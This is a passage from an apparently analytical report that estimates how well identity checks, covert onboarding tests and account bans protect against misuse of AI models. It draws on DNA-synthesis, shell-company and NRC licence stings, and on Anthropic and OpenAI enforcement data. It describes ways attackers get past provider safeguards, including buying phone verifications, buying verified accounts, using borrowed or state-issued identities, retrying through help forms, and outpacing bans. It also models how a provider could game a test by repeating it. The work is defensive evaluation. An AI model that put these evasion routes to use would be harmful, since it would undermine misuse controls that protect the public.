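Temoshok and colleagues wrote the guidelines for US federal agencies, but other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. The guidelines define three *identity assurance levels* (IALs), each building on the one before.

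| Level | What the applicant goes through | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of evidence; an automated face match is optional | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of stolen personal data |
| IAL2 | More evidence, and stricter proof that it belongs to the applicant | Targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, simple deception |
| IAL3 | A session on site with a trained employee, who collects a biometric such as a face image | Advanced forgery, theft and deception |

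A selfie check from home can't reach IAL3, however good the software is. The identity assurance levels resemble the threat statements that nuclear plants use, since each lists the attacks it should withstand. But they are less specific because they don't specify the attacker's budget or number of attempts.

The guidelines also set numerical limits. Document-checking software may accept at most 10% of fakes and reject at most 10% of genuine documents. Face matching may confuse two people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and miss a genuine match at most once in 100. A remote liveness test must let through fewer than 7% of impostor attacks. Temoshok and colleagues also require measures to stop rejected applicants from working out which of their details were right, which should slow their learning from one attempt to the next.

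A limit of 10% for fake documents happens to equal the weakest credit normally given in LOPA, so a product that only just meets the limit has no margin for retries.

### Why the error rates don't multiply

Most frauds have to defeat only one of the document check, the liveness test and the face match, so the three can't be multiplied together as if they were separate layers. Doing so at the NIST limits gives 0.1 × 0.07 × 0.0001, or 7 in ten million, which would seriously understate the chance that a fraud succeeds.

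| What the applicant presents | Part that has to catch it | Failure rate at the NIST limit |
|---|---|---|
| A forged document with their own portrait | Document check | 0.1 |
| Another person's document and their own face | Face match | 0.0001, or about 0.001 if the two are demographically similar |
| Another person's document and a physical fake of that person's face | Liveness test | Just under 0.07 |
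| A genuine document whose owner takes the selfie for them | None | 1 |
| Their own genuine document | None | 1 |

The 0.001 is ten times the NIST limit, based on the tenfold increase in the DHS Demonstration. The 0.1 may be too high for an invented name, which a search of official records could expose. If an attacker can choose among these routes, the correct PFD is still the highest of their rates, not their product. The PFD also has to include mistakes by reviewers and support staff, which only a test of the whole sign-up process can measure.

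### What a verified account costs

Another way to judge a barrier is by what people charge to get past it. Many platforms text a verification code to a new user's phone, and sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for their customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

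The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also differ by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.08 for Shopify, $0.10 for X, $0.11 for LinkedIn, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms in the index. However, a code sent to a phone proves only that somebody can read messages to that number, so its price is a guide to the cost of an ordinary account, not of one that has passed a document and face check.

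At these prices, some controls cost an attacker little. Phone verification for twenty accounts costs about $5 at the US average. The illustrative attacker in the earlier threat statement, who has $1,000 to spend, could buy about 3,800 US verifications or 200 Japanese ones. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules, so identity checks by phone companies may have some effect. But a Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about American elections, so an attacker can buy numbers from the cheapest country if the platform accepts them from anywhere.

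Prices matter more when a task needs many accounts. If a task takes *N* requests and each account lasts for *k* requests before a ban, then

cost of accounts = (*N* ÷ *k*) × price ÷ share of purchases that work

Someone who sends 1,000 requests and is banned after every 20 needs 50 accounts. If each purchase costs $0.26 and 21% succeed, the accounts cost about $62, assuming that buyers also pay for failed purchases. If getting each account past an ID check instead cost $50 and always worked, they would cost $2,500. All these inputs are invented except the $0.26 and the 21%, but the example illustrates why a higher price does more against spam and influence campaigns, which need many accounts, than against someone who needs one account for an afternoon.

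A price can't be converted into a probability of failure on demand (PFD). When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, the codes worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. The team attributed much of the difference to whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers. Prices also respond to demand, so a price rise doesn't necessarily mean that a check has become stronger. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, and the researchers think influence campaigns were probably buying more accounts.

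The success rates from the trial purchases are more useful than the prices. If one seller's codes work more than 90% of the time, phone verification has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) above 0.9 against anyone who finds that seller, and it should get no credit as a protection layer. An analyst would learn much more from a similar trial with ID-verified AI accounts than from their price.

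### Which weakness matters for which attacker

The simplest case is a novice who signs up with their own passport. The document is genuine, the face matches, and the person is alive, so the check correctly approves them. A perfect identity check doesn't stop a first-time offender who uses their true name. If a share *t* of would-be misusers do this, and the check fails against a share *q* of the rest, then

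PFD of the check = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q*

If 30% of misusers use their true names, the PFD can't fall below 0.3 even with flawless software. With *q* at 0.05, the PFD falls to 0.1 only if no more than about one misuser in 20 uses their own name. Temoshok and colleagues don't present identity proofing as a solution to this problem, and they leave a person's suitability for a service outside the scope of the guidelines.

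Identity proofing may still deter novices, who know that the company can name them to the police. It can also make a ban last if the provider recognises the person when they return. The guidelines let a provider compare an applicant's face with those of existing customers, but a person must review any match before the provider refuses the application. The guidelines cap false alarms at one in 1,000 searches but set no limit on missed duplicates. People who disguise themselves to avoid recognition also seem to be harder to detect than impersonators. For type 4 attacks, Ngan and colleagues found that even the best algorithm missed 62% of attempts to avoid recognition when it rejected 1% of genuine images, compared with 13% for impersonation.

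Error rates at sign-up hardly matter when someone buys a verified account, because another person has already passed the check. Unless the provider confirms that the person logging in is the one it verified, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) against a buyer depends on how easy such accounts are to find and how soon the provider closes them. Asking for a new selfie later would help, because the seller would have to cooperate again.

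A criminal group can use forged or borrowed identities. The document check matters most against forgeries, but it did badly in the DHS tests. Borrowed identities are a worse problem because a willing owner can supply both the genuine document and the live face. Only the search for risk signals, such as many accounts on one device, is then left to catch them. Temoshok and colleagues also warn of collusion wherever a provider's staff take part in identity decisions, and require controls against it. A bribed employee could defeat the document check and the face match together, which would be another common-cause failure.

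A state can issue genuine documents in false names. The strongest evidence in the NIST scheme is a document with the issuer's digital signature, but checking that signature confirms only that the issuing government made the document. If that government is the attacker, the signature will still be valid. A state can also set up a front company with a real registration, staff and address. The NIST guidelines apply only to individuals, so their error limits don't cover checks on businesses. The provider then has to find out who controls the company and what it wants the model for, and neither DHS nor NIST measured that in these tests.

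## Covert tests of customer onboarding

The DHS and NIST tests measured software and left out the reviewers who decide on applications, the support staff who handle complaints, and any judgement about what a customer wants the model for. A *covert test* can include all of these. Authorised testers pose as customers to see whether the control stops them, and the staff who run it don't know about the test. This is the closest equivalent to the proof test of a shut-off valve, in which somebody triggers the valve to check that it closes.

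Covert tests have targeted firms that set up companies, DNA manufacturers, and officials who license radioactive material. Like AI providers, these firms and officials have to judge remotely whether a stranger is who they claim to be and has a legitimate purpose.

### Companies with no named owner

A shell company does no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account, which makes it useful for laundering money if nobody knows who owns it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, wants every company to be traceable to its real owner. Firms that sell shell companies are therefore supposed to check their customers' identities.

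Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested this by email. They invented consultants who asked for a company and wanted to know which identity documents they would need. In *Global Shell Games*, their original report, the invented customers included would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers as well as low-risk ones. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, give these results for the first round, which ran in 2010 and 2011 and covered almost 3,800 firms:

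| Outcome | Approaches | Share of all approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61% | |
| Refusal | 747 | 10% | 27% |
| Firm asked for ID | 1,418 | 20% | 51% |
| Firm asked for no ID | 616 | 9% | 22% |

The failure rate is 9% of all approaches, or 22% of those that got a reply. Findley and colleagues sometimes use the lower figure, reasoning that a customer who gets no answer doesn't get an untraceable company either. That is generous, because a firm that ignores foreigners isn't checking anyone's identity. In the United States, 78% of approaches got no reply, probably because many firms serve only domestic customers. Of the 660 that got one, 274 (42%) led to an offer without ID. An AI provider's sign-up page responds to everybody, so the rate among replies is the better comparison.

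In a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020 and 2021, 10% led to offers without ID, so a customer needed about ten approaches on average to find a firm that didn't ask for it. The researchers had searched for firms differently, so the small rise from the first round may not reflect a real change, but the results showed no improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

The firms also refused risky and harmless-looking customers at nearly the same rate, although FATF expects them to look harder at risky ones. The team then tested banks. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) describe how they formed shell companies with different risk profiles and asked for corporate accounts. The sample included about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) by ICIJ, a network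 of investigative journalists. Findley and colleagues report that risk made remarkably little difference there too.

These experiments also show that published rules are a poor guide to practice. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms in 176 countries with the grades FATF's assessors gave those countries. The grades for customer checks predicted virtually none of the variation between firms, and the grade for tracing owners explained less than 4% of it. Findley and colleagues found a closer match with a broader index of national laws, but that index still explained only 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. An AI provider's description of its own checks may be no better a guide to how it carries them out.

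The shell-company figures may overstate non-compliance because the researchers counted offers, and some firms might have asked for ID before completing the sale. But the figures could also understate it, because the researchers found firms mainly through internet searches, and Allred and colleagues expect less visible firms to comply less.

### DNA from the 1918 influenza virus

In testimony to the US Senate, Esvelt (2024) described how his team at MIT, with FBI approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA companies. The customer used a pseudonym and had no ties to influenza research, but 36 of the companies shipped the fragments.

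Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) published the full account in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*. They designed the orders so that a company following the US guidance of the time would detect them. The guidance advised companies that found a dangerous sequence to ask the customer's institution whether the research was legitimate. Only one of the 36 companies asked for evidence of legitimacy. It asked because it had detected ricin, a toxin also in the order, and it shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

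The companies broke no law, because the guidance was voluntary and the fragments were legal to sell. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members screen orders, later told the researchers that they had detected the sequences and shipped them because it was legal. They also said that asking for authorisation would lose them customers. So the test couldn't show how many companies missed the sequences and how many detected them but shipped anyway. The customer received the fragments in both cases, but a company would fix the two problems differently.

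The IGSC called the study misleading. It replied that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both sequences and customers correctly (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). This is hard to reconcile with Edison and colleagues' account that the customer gave the contact details of a desk-based non-profit with no laboratory. If the companies did know of a link to MIT, the test is weaker evidence of how they treat strangers, although they could still have checked with MIT.

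In a retest that avoided part of this dispute, the researchers ordered undisguised influenza fragments from eight US firms outside the IGSC, several weeks after they expected law enforcement to have spoken with the companies. All eight shipped the fragments, and none verified the customer's identity, asked for authorisation or reported the order. The retest doesn't address the IGSC's defence of its own members, but it suggests that a warning alone didn't change what the other firms did.

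### Licences for radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress. In 2007, at the request of a congressional subcommittee, its investigators applied for a radioactive-materials licence in the name of a business that existed only on paper, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent them a genuine one. World Nuclear News' *Lapses exposed at the NRC* reports that the licence took four weeks to get and that the NRC neither searched for the company online nor checked state registers.

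The same investigators did not get a licence in Maryland, which issues its own. PBS News Hour (2007) reported that officials there told them inspectors would have to visit the company as part of a seven-month process. The NRC then began to require face-to-face meetings with applicants.

In 2015 GAO tested the improved system with three fictitious companies, each with a leased but empty office. The investigators did nothing to prepare the offices and expected an inspector's visit to end each application, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Two applications failed as they should have, but the third company got its licence. GAO then got commitments from several sellers to supply material that, in total, fell into a more dangerous category than the licence allowed. One person using many AI accounts poses a similar problem.

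GAO sent the applications in the first half of 2015 and didn't tell NRC staff until October, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes a later undercover investigation, in which GAO checked whether the NRC and the states had fixed the weaknesses from 2007 and 2015. Few access controls have had three covert tests by the same outside body over 15 years.

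### What is public about AI providers

No one seems to have published a covert test of how an AI provider admits customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't report one in their programme documents. The closest published evidence covers single steps. For example, DHS tested document checkers, and the Cambridge team made trial purchases of phone verifications.

A company, an auditor or a government institute may well have run such a test and kept it confidential, as has happened with DNA companies. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) draws on three unpublished tests of those companies. Its authors worked on one and reviewed the evidence from the other two. The paper says all three support the view that screening across the industry is inadequate. The studies remain unpublished to avoid revealing specific weaknesses or showing criminals which companies screen.

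These reasons are fair, but secrecy prevents outsiders from auditing a claimed failure rate. A provider could still describe the attacker and publish the number of trials and failures without revealing how the testers got in. GAO kept further details of its 2022 covert test for a separate report. Edison and colleagues told the DNA companies what they had found more than 90 days before making it public, which gave the companies time to respond.

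### Designing a test for an AI provider

The testers need a written description of the attacker they are imitating, like the threat statements for nuclear plants. The limits in this table are invented:

| Attacker | Budget | Time | Attempts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | $100 | One week | 3 | Ordinary account |
| Persistent individual | $1,000 | One month | 10 | Individual access with fewer refusals |
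| Organised group | $50,000 | Three months | 30 | Access for an approved organisation |

Each trial is a whole campaign within these limits, including retries, because a protection layer has to stop those too. Anthropic, for example, lets people retry a failed ID check, and Forrester reports that anyone who runs out of attempts can use an online help form. A tester who gave up after the first rejection would never reach the help form, where a staff member might make a mistake.

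The test should also include harmless applicants. If the provider rejects 60% of suspicious applicants and 58% of harmless ones, it is turning people away almost at random, and a persistent attacker will get through. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned a similar comparison for DNA companies in *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, where testers vary both the customer's attributes and the risk of the sequence ordered. Testers of an AI provider would vary the applicant's background and the level of access requested.

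#### What counts as getting in

The testers and the provider should agree beforehand on what counts as gaining access. Opening an account isn't enough if the scenario requires a restricted model. A better criterion is getting an answer to a harmless question that the provider has configured only the restricted model to answer. The testers then never have to ask for anything dangerous.

A ban counts as a successful stop only if it comes before the tester has received as many answers as a real attacker would need. Testers should record later bans separately and put technical faults and unanswered applications in their own category. In the shell-company experiment, the failure rate changed by a factor of two and a half depending on how non-responses were counted.

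The testers should also record what happens after a rejection. The Institute for Progress' model of a DNA buyer who keeps trying includes the chance that a company reports a rejected order to the police. In a simplified version, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each rejection leads with probability *r* to an investigation that ends the campaign. If the attacker otherwise never gives up, the chance of eventual success is

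*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (*p* = 0.1) and nobody reports the rejected ones, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If half of the rejections end the campaign, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 18%. In the retest of eight DNA firms, nobody reported the order.

#### Every sales channel

Since attackers will use the weakest channel, testers have to try all of them, including the provider's own website, its sales team, cloud platforms that offer its models, and resellers. Under IGSC rules, members don't sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers unless the resellers identify the end users and demonstrate that they comply, according to Epstein and colleagues. An AI provider with a similar rule could test it by having someone apply through a reseller.

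#### Who knows and who gives permission

Reviewers, support staff and the outside ID company's employees shouldn't know about the test. A few people at the provider who don't run the checks must know, so that they can stop a false alarm from turning into a police investigation. The provider shouldn't use the results to punish individual reviewers, because that would give them a reason to reject anyone unusual.

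Testers need more than the provider's consent. Using a forged government document may be a crime even with that consent, and cloud platforms and resellers have their own terms. This favours a government body, or a private tester working with one. Edison and colleagues placed their orders with law enforcement's knowledge. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, report that a university ethics board cleared the shell-company study. Allred and colleagues defended the deception by arguing that each firm spent only five to ten minutes on a reply, that they anonymised the data, and that asking openly would have biased the answers. Testing OpenAI without permission would break its ban on unsolicited safety testing, so independent researchers can't easily run such tests themselves.

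Governments haven't filled this gap for DNA screening either. A 2023 executive order required the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for DNA screening, but the department had not produced them when the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. The framework for federally funded research let companies attest to their own screening. According to the Institute for Progress, later tests showed that some companies that claimed to screen didn't screen well enough. Several conditions in the AI access programmes also rely on attestation.

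#### Testing again after a change

The provider needs a new test if it changes its ID company, adds a reseller or rewrites the reviewers' instructions. It also needs one if it switches to automated review, which is likely. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which AI-assisted customer screening was at least as accurate as a human reviewer and cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04. That's a strong reason to switch, but accuracy on ordinary customers doesn't show how the new system performs against someone trying to fool it.

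### How many trials a credit needs

Suppose a check lets a tester in with probability *p* per trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it stops all *n* testers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, analysts reject values of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value left, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Thirty clean trials put an upper bound of about 0.1 on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and 300 lower it to about 0.01. No single response in the operator drills had more than 12 clean trials, which rule out only failure rates above 22%.

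If some testers get in, the provider needs more trials. The exact numbers come from the same reasoning, applied to the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer:

| Testers who got in | Trials needed for 0.1 | Trials needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 |

Suppose a provider runs 60 campaigns and two get in. The result falls just short of the evidence needed for a PFD of 0.1, even though the observed failure rate is only 3.3%. If the true rate were 10%, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures would be 0.002, 0.012 and 0.039, which add up to 0.053, just above the 0.05 limit.

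In GAO's 2015 test, one of three applications succeeded. This showed that the system could fail but not how often, since the 90% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 2% to 86%. The DNA result is much clearer. Of 38 companies, 36 shipped, and the lower end of the same interval is 84% for orders of that kind. But this rate describes the industry, because the researchers sampled many companies. Testers have to run many campaigns against a single provider before they can give that provider credit.

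A provider that wants to pass should also aim for a failure rate well below its target. A check that fails 5% of the time, half the target rate, has only a 21% chance of producing 30 clean trials. A provider that fails the test may be tempted to repeat it until it gets a clean set. A check that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of passing a 30-trial test, but if the provider can run the test 16 times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 50%. The tester should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and publish every set. Allred and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they started.

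Thirty campaigns by the same tester with the same documents are closer to one trial than to thirty, because a document that passes once will probably pass again. The campaigns need to vary the tester, identity and story. Testers also have to avoid giving the test away, since staff who catch one tester may look harder at the next. In the shell-company experiment, the researchers waited at least three months before approaching the same firm again.

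This makes a PFD of 0.01 very hard to support. The direct cost is manageable, since 299 campaigns at the persistent individual's budget of $1,000 each would cost at most $299,000, plus the testers' pay. But 299 unusual applications in one month might attract attention, and if the testers spread them over a year, the provider will probably have changed its process before they finish. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their cyber programmes' login rules or tiers several times in 2026. A PFD of 0.1 needs only about 30 campaigns per attacker class and channel, which a provider could finish between changes.

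### Whether testers behave like attackers

The main objection to covert tests is that the testers aren't criminals. They may do better than real attackers because they have professional support and no fear of arrest. The IGSC made this kind of complaint about the 1918 test, since a customer whom companies associate with MIT has credibility that most attackers lack. Testers may also do worse, because they have to obey the law, stop when the budget runs out, and haven't had years of training in fraud.

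The testers' lack of fear is less of a problem than it seems, because deterrence should be counted in the frequency of attempts, not in the PFD. Fear could still matter during a campaign if a real attacker gave up after the first request for more information. The testers can allow for this by also reporting how many of them got in without facing such a request.

Differences in skill between testers and real attackers matter more. If a tester with $1,000 and a month gets in, an attacker with more money and time probably can too, so the result is informative even if the tester imitated the attacker poorly. If no tester gets in, that supports credit only against attackers who are no more capable than the testers. Thirty failed attempts by people imitating lone novices give no reason to trust the check against an organised group. For state-backed teams with genuine documents in false names, a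 lawful test may not be possible without a government's help. Until somebody runs one, the PFD for that class of attacker stays at 1.

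## Enforcement records: what account bans show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it closes, and these figures concern real users instead of testers:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
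| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The latest ban total is nearly eight times the previous one. Between 3% and 5% of bans led to an appeal in each period, so appeals grew at roughly the same rate as bans. Reversals grew much faster, from 1,700 to 42,000.

OpenAI and Google don't seem to publish comparable totals. OpenAI mainly describes individual operations it has shut down, which gives more detail about a few cases but no overall count.

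### The jump in early 2026

Anthropic (2026) doesn't explain the jump or break the total down by type of violation. A change of definition could account for part of the longer trend. Anthropic's first report (Anthropic, 2025) and its report on the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) mentioned only violations of the usage policy. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. But the wider wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it can't explain the later rise to 11.4 million.

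Identity checks are a more likely cause. Anthropic introduced them in April 2026, in the middle of the period. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country such as China or Russia can trigger a check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. If a reseller abandons a thousand throwaway accounts when asked for a passport, those accounts add a thousand bans to the total.

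Anthropic's growth probably contributed too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about eightfold. The match with the rise in bans may be a coincidence, since revenue doesn't measure the number of accounts. Bans also fell by more than a third in early 2025, while the company was growing.

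Dangerous use probably accounts for a small share of account bans. Anthropic banned 2.1 million accounts in 2025. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Even if the 832 leave out many cyber cases, most bans must have been for something else.

### Why a ban count isn't a failure rate

To give bans a probability of failure on demand (PFD), an analyst would need

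PFD = 1 − (misuse campaigns stopped in time ÷ all misuse campaigns)

Anthropic's totals include neither number. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people for dangerous use. If there were 1,100 such people, it missed 9% of them, and if there were 100,000, it missed 99%. The number of bans may also rise because misuse has increased, detection has improved, or the rules have become stricter.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of users. Anthropic found one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI laboratories. Counting accounts can instead understate the number of users, because a single account that Anthropic traced to a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

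The totals also don't include how much a user had done before the ban. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea. In a stock-market filing, the company estimated that customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of their use was presumably harmless, and much of the rest may have broken only commercial rules. But customers had paid for a great deal of use that Anthropic later judged to be against its rules, and the estimate leaves out violators it never identified.

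#### Estimating how many got away

A provider could look for missed violators by examining a random sample of accounts it hasn't banned. This works for common violations but not for rare ones. If reviewers check 10,000 accounts and find no dangerous user, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the same calculation as for clean trials in a covert test. On a service with 100 million accounts, that rate would mean 30,000 dangerous users.

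A provider could better estimate total misuse by comparing two separate searches, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples. Suppose its classifiers find 80 misuse operations, and human investigators who work without the classifiers' results find 50. If 20 operations are on both lists, the classifiers caught 40% of those the investigators found. If they caught about 40% of all operations too, the total is about 200. The two methods together found 110, so both missed about 90. This estimate is too low if the same operations are easy for both methods to find, which is likely.

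Anthropic has some of the data needed to estimate what share of misuse its monitoring catches. Of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, two came to light through outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't say whether its own systems had already flagged either of them. Its staff also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the worrying ones its monitoring had already caught.

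Anthropic breaks down its child-safety reports by detection method. In the first half of 2026, it sent 12,614 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material after matching uploads against a list of known images. It sent another 2,018 after a classifier recognised images that weren't on the list. Matching alone would have missed the images behind about 14% of these reports. A similar breakdown for bans would be much more informative than the total.

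### Whether a ban comes in time

A ban, like an operator's response to an alarm, has three stages. First, a classifier or an investigator has to detect the misuse. Someone then has to decide that it is a violation and work out which accounts are involved. Finally, the provider has to close the accounts and cancel any keys and open sessions. The ban prevents the misuse only if all three stages finish before the user has what they need.

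Under the rule for plant operators, a response should take no more than half the time between the first deviation and the accident. For a ban, that time starts with the first request that serves the forbidden purpose. Some delay is deliberate, since Anthropic lists "repeated violations" among its grounds for a ban and often warns users first. Waiting for a second or third violation protects people who ask one odd question, but it leaves less time to respond.

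Suppose, for illustration, that a provider takes an average of three days to notice a campaign, six to investigate it and one to close the accounts. If the attacker works at a steady pace, the share of the work completed by the day of the ban is ten days divided by the number of days the whole campaign would take.

Real response times vary around the average, so some campaigns will finish before the ban and others won't. If a ban is equally likely on any day, *T* is the average response time and *L* the length of the campaign, then

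chance that the campaign finishes before the ban = e^(−*L* ÷ *T*)

| Campaign | Time needed | Share done by day 10 | Chance of finishing before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous answer | 1 minute | 100% | Over 99.9% |
| Network break-in | 3 hours | 100% | 99% |
| Short propaganda campaign | 12 days | 83% | 30% |
| Long software project | 40 days | 25% | 2% |

The same team working at the same speed is almost useless against the first two but quite effective against the last. To reach a PFD of 0.1, the campaign has to last about 2.3 times as long as the average response. The plant rule requires at least twice as long. At that minimum, the PFD is 0.135 under this assumption, which is close to the standard credit.

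The formula leaves out campaigns that the provider never notices. If these are a share *m* of the total, then

PFD = *m* + (1 − *m*) × e^(−*L* ÷ *T*)

With *m* at 0.2, the PFD stays above 0.2 however long the campaign lasts. Faster investigation can't bring it below that, because the missed cases never reach investigators.

A ban should get a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 for any harm that needs only one answer. Only measures that act on the request itself, such as a refusal or a filter, are fast enough. In May 2026, for example, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and the investigation and bans came afterwards.

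### Break-ins that take hours

Attackers who use AI to break into networks often work faster than an investigation can. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes breaches that took two to three hours. In one, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands ransoms, went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Under the plant rule, Anthropic would have had 90 minutes to notice, decide and act.

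Anthropic gave a timeline for an earlier case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

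Ten days is reasonably quick for an investigation of that size, but far longer than a single break-in takes. LOPA treats each scenario separately, so whether the bans count as protection depends on the victim. They came too late for the organisations that the group had already entered, but they may have protected others on the list. Anthropic also warned organisations that were affected. It would be fair to credit the bans only for organisations the attackers hadn't yet reached, and Anthropic hasn't published the dates of the individual intrusions that would show how many there were.

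A provider has more time to stop a long campaign against many victims, but it doesn't always manage to. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

These cases probably make enforcement look slower than it usually is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and an operation it stopped on the first day would give it little to report.

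### Influence campaigns that take months

Propaganda takes longer to do damage, because somebody has to publish it and people have to believe it. An AI provider may also see an operation while the operators are still planning it, whereas a social media company usually sees only the finished posts.

Anthropic measures the results on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. It rated eight of its nine influence cases:

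| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| One | 1 |
| Two | 3 |
| Three | 3 |
| Four | 1 |

One of the Category Two cases was a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. Most of those that Anthropic identified had attracted few readers. The ban came too late to stop thousands of articles from being published, but probably in time to keep them from misleading the public. The operation might have failed even without the ban. In the Category Four case, a radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast the material every day. The station had existed since 2017, so it already had listeners when the operators began using Claude.

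OpenAI banned the Russian and Iranian operators later in the process. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes the two groups. The Iranian group used seven invented journalists and had placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Closing the accounts couldn't remove those articles.

The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. The operators claimed to have used a forged email address in May 2026, five months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI could have closed the accounts well before it published the report, so the delay may have been shorter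 than five months.

Even a fast ban might have changed little in the Russian case. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which they would otherwise have had to write themselves. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it to produce campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Publicly exposing the centre probably did more damage to the operation, because it revealed to those employees and their readers who was behind it.

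### Harm that continues after a ban

The effect of a ban also depends on whether the misuse requires continued access to the model. A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Those conversations needed a new reply from the model every few seconds, so closing the accounts stops the fraud immediately, at least until the studio connects another model.

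A banned user can keep what they have already built with the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. It runs on the service's own computers with its own AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban stopped the consultant from developing the system further but did not stop its use.

The ban on a group in Yemen came partway through its weapons project. The group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It evidently still needed help, so losing access may have slowed it down, but it had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

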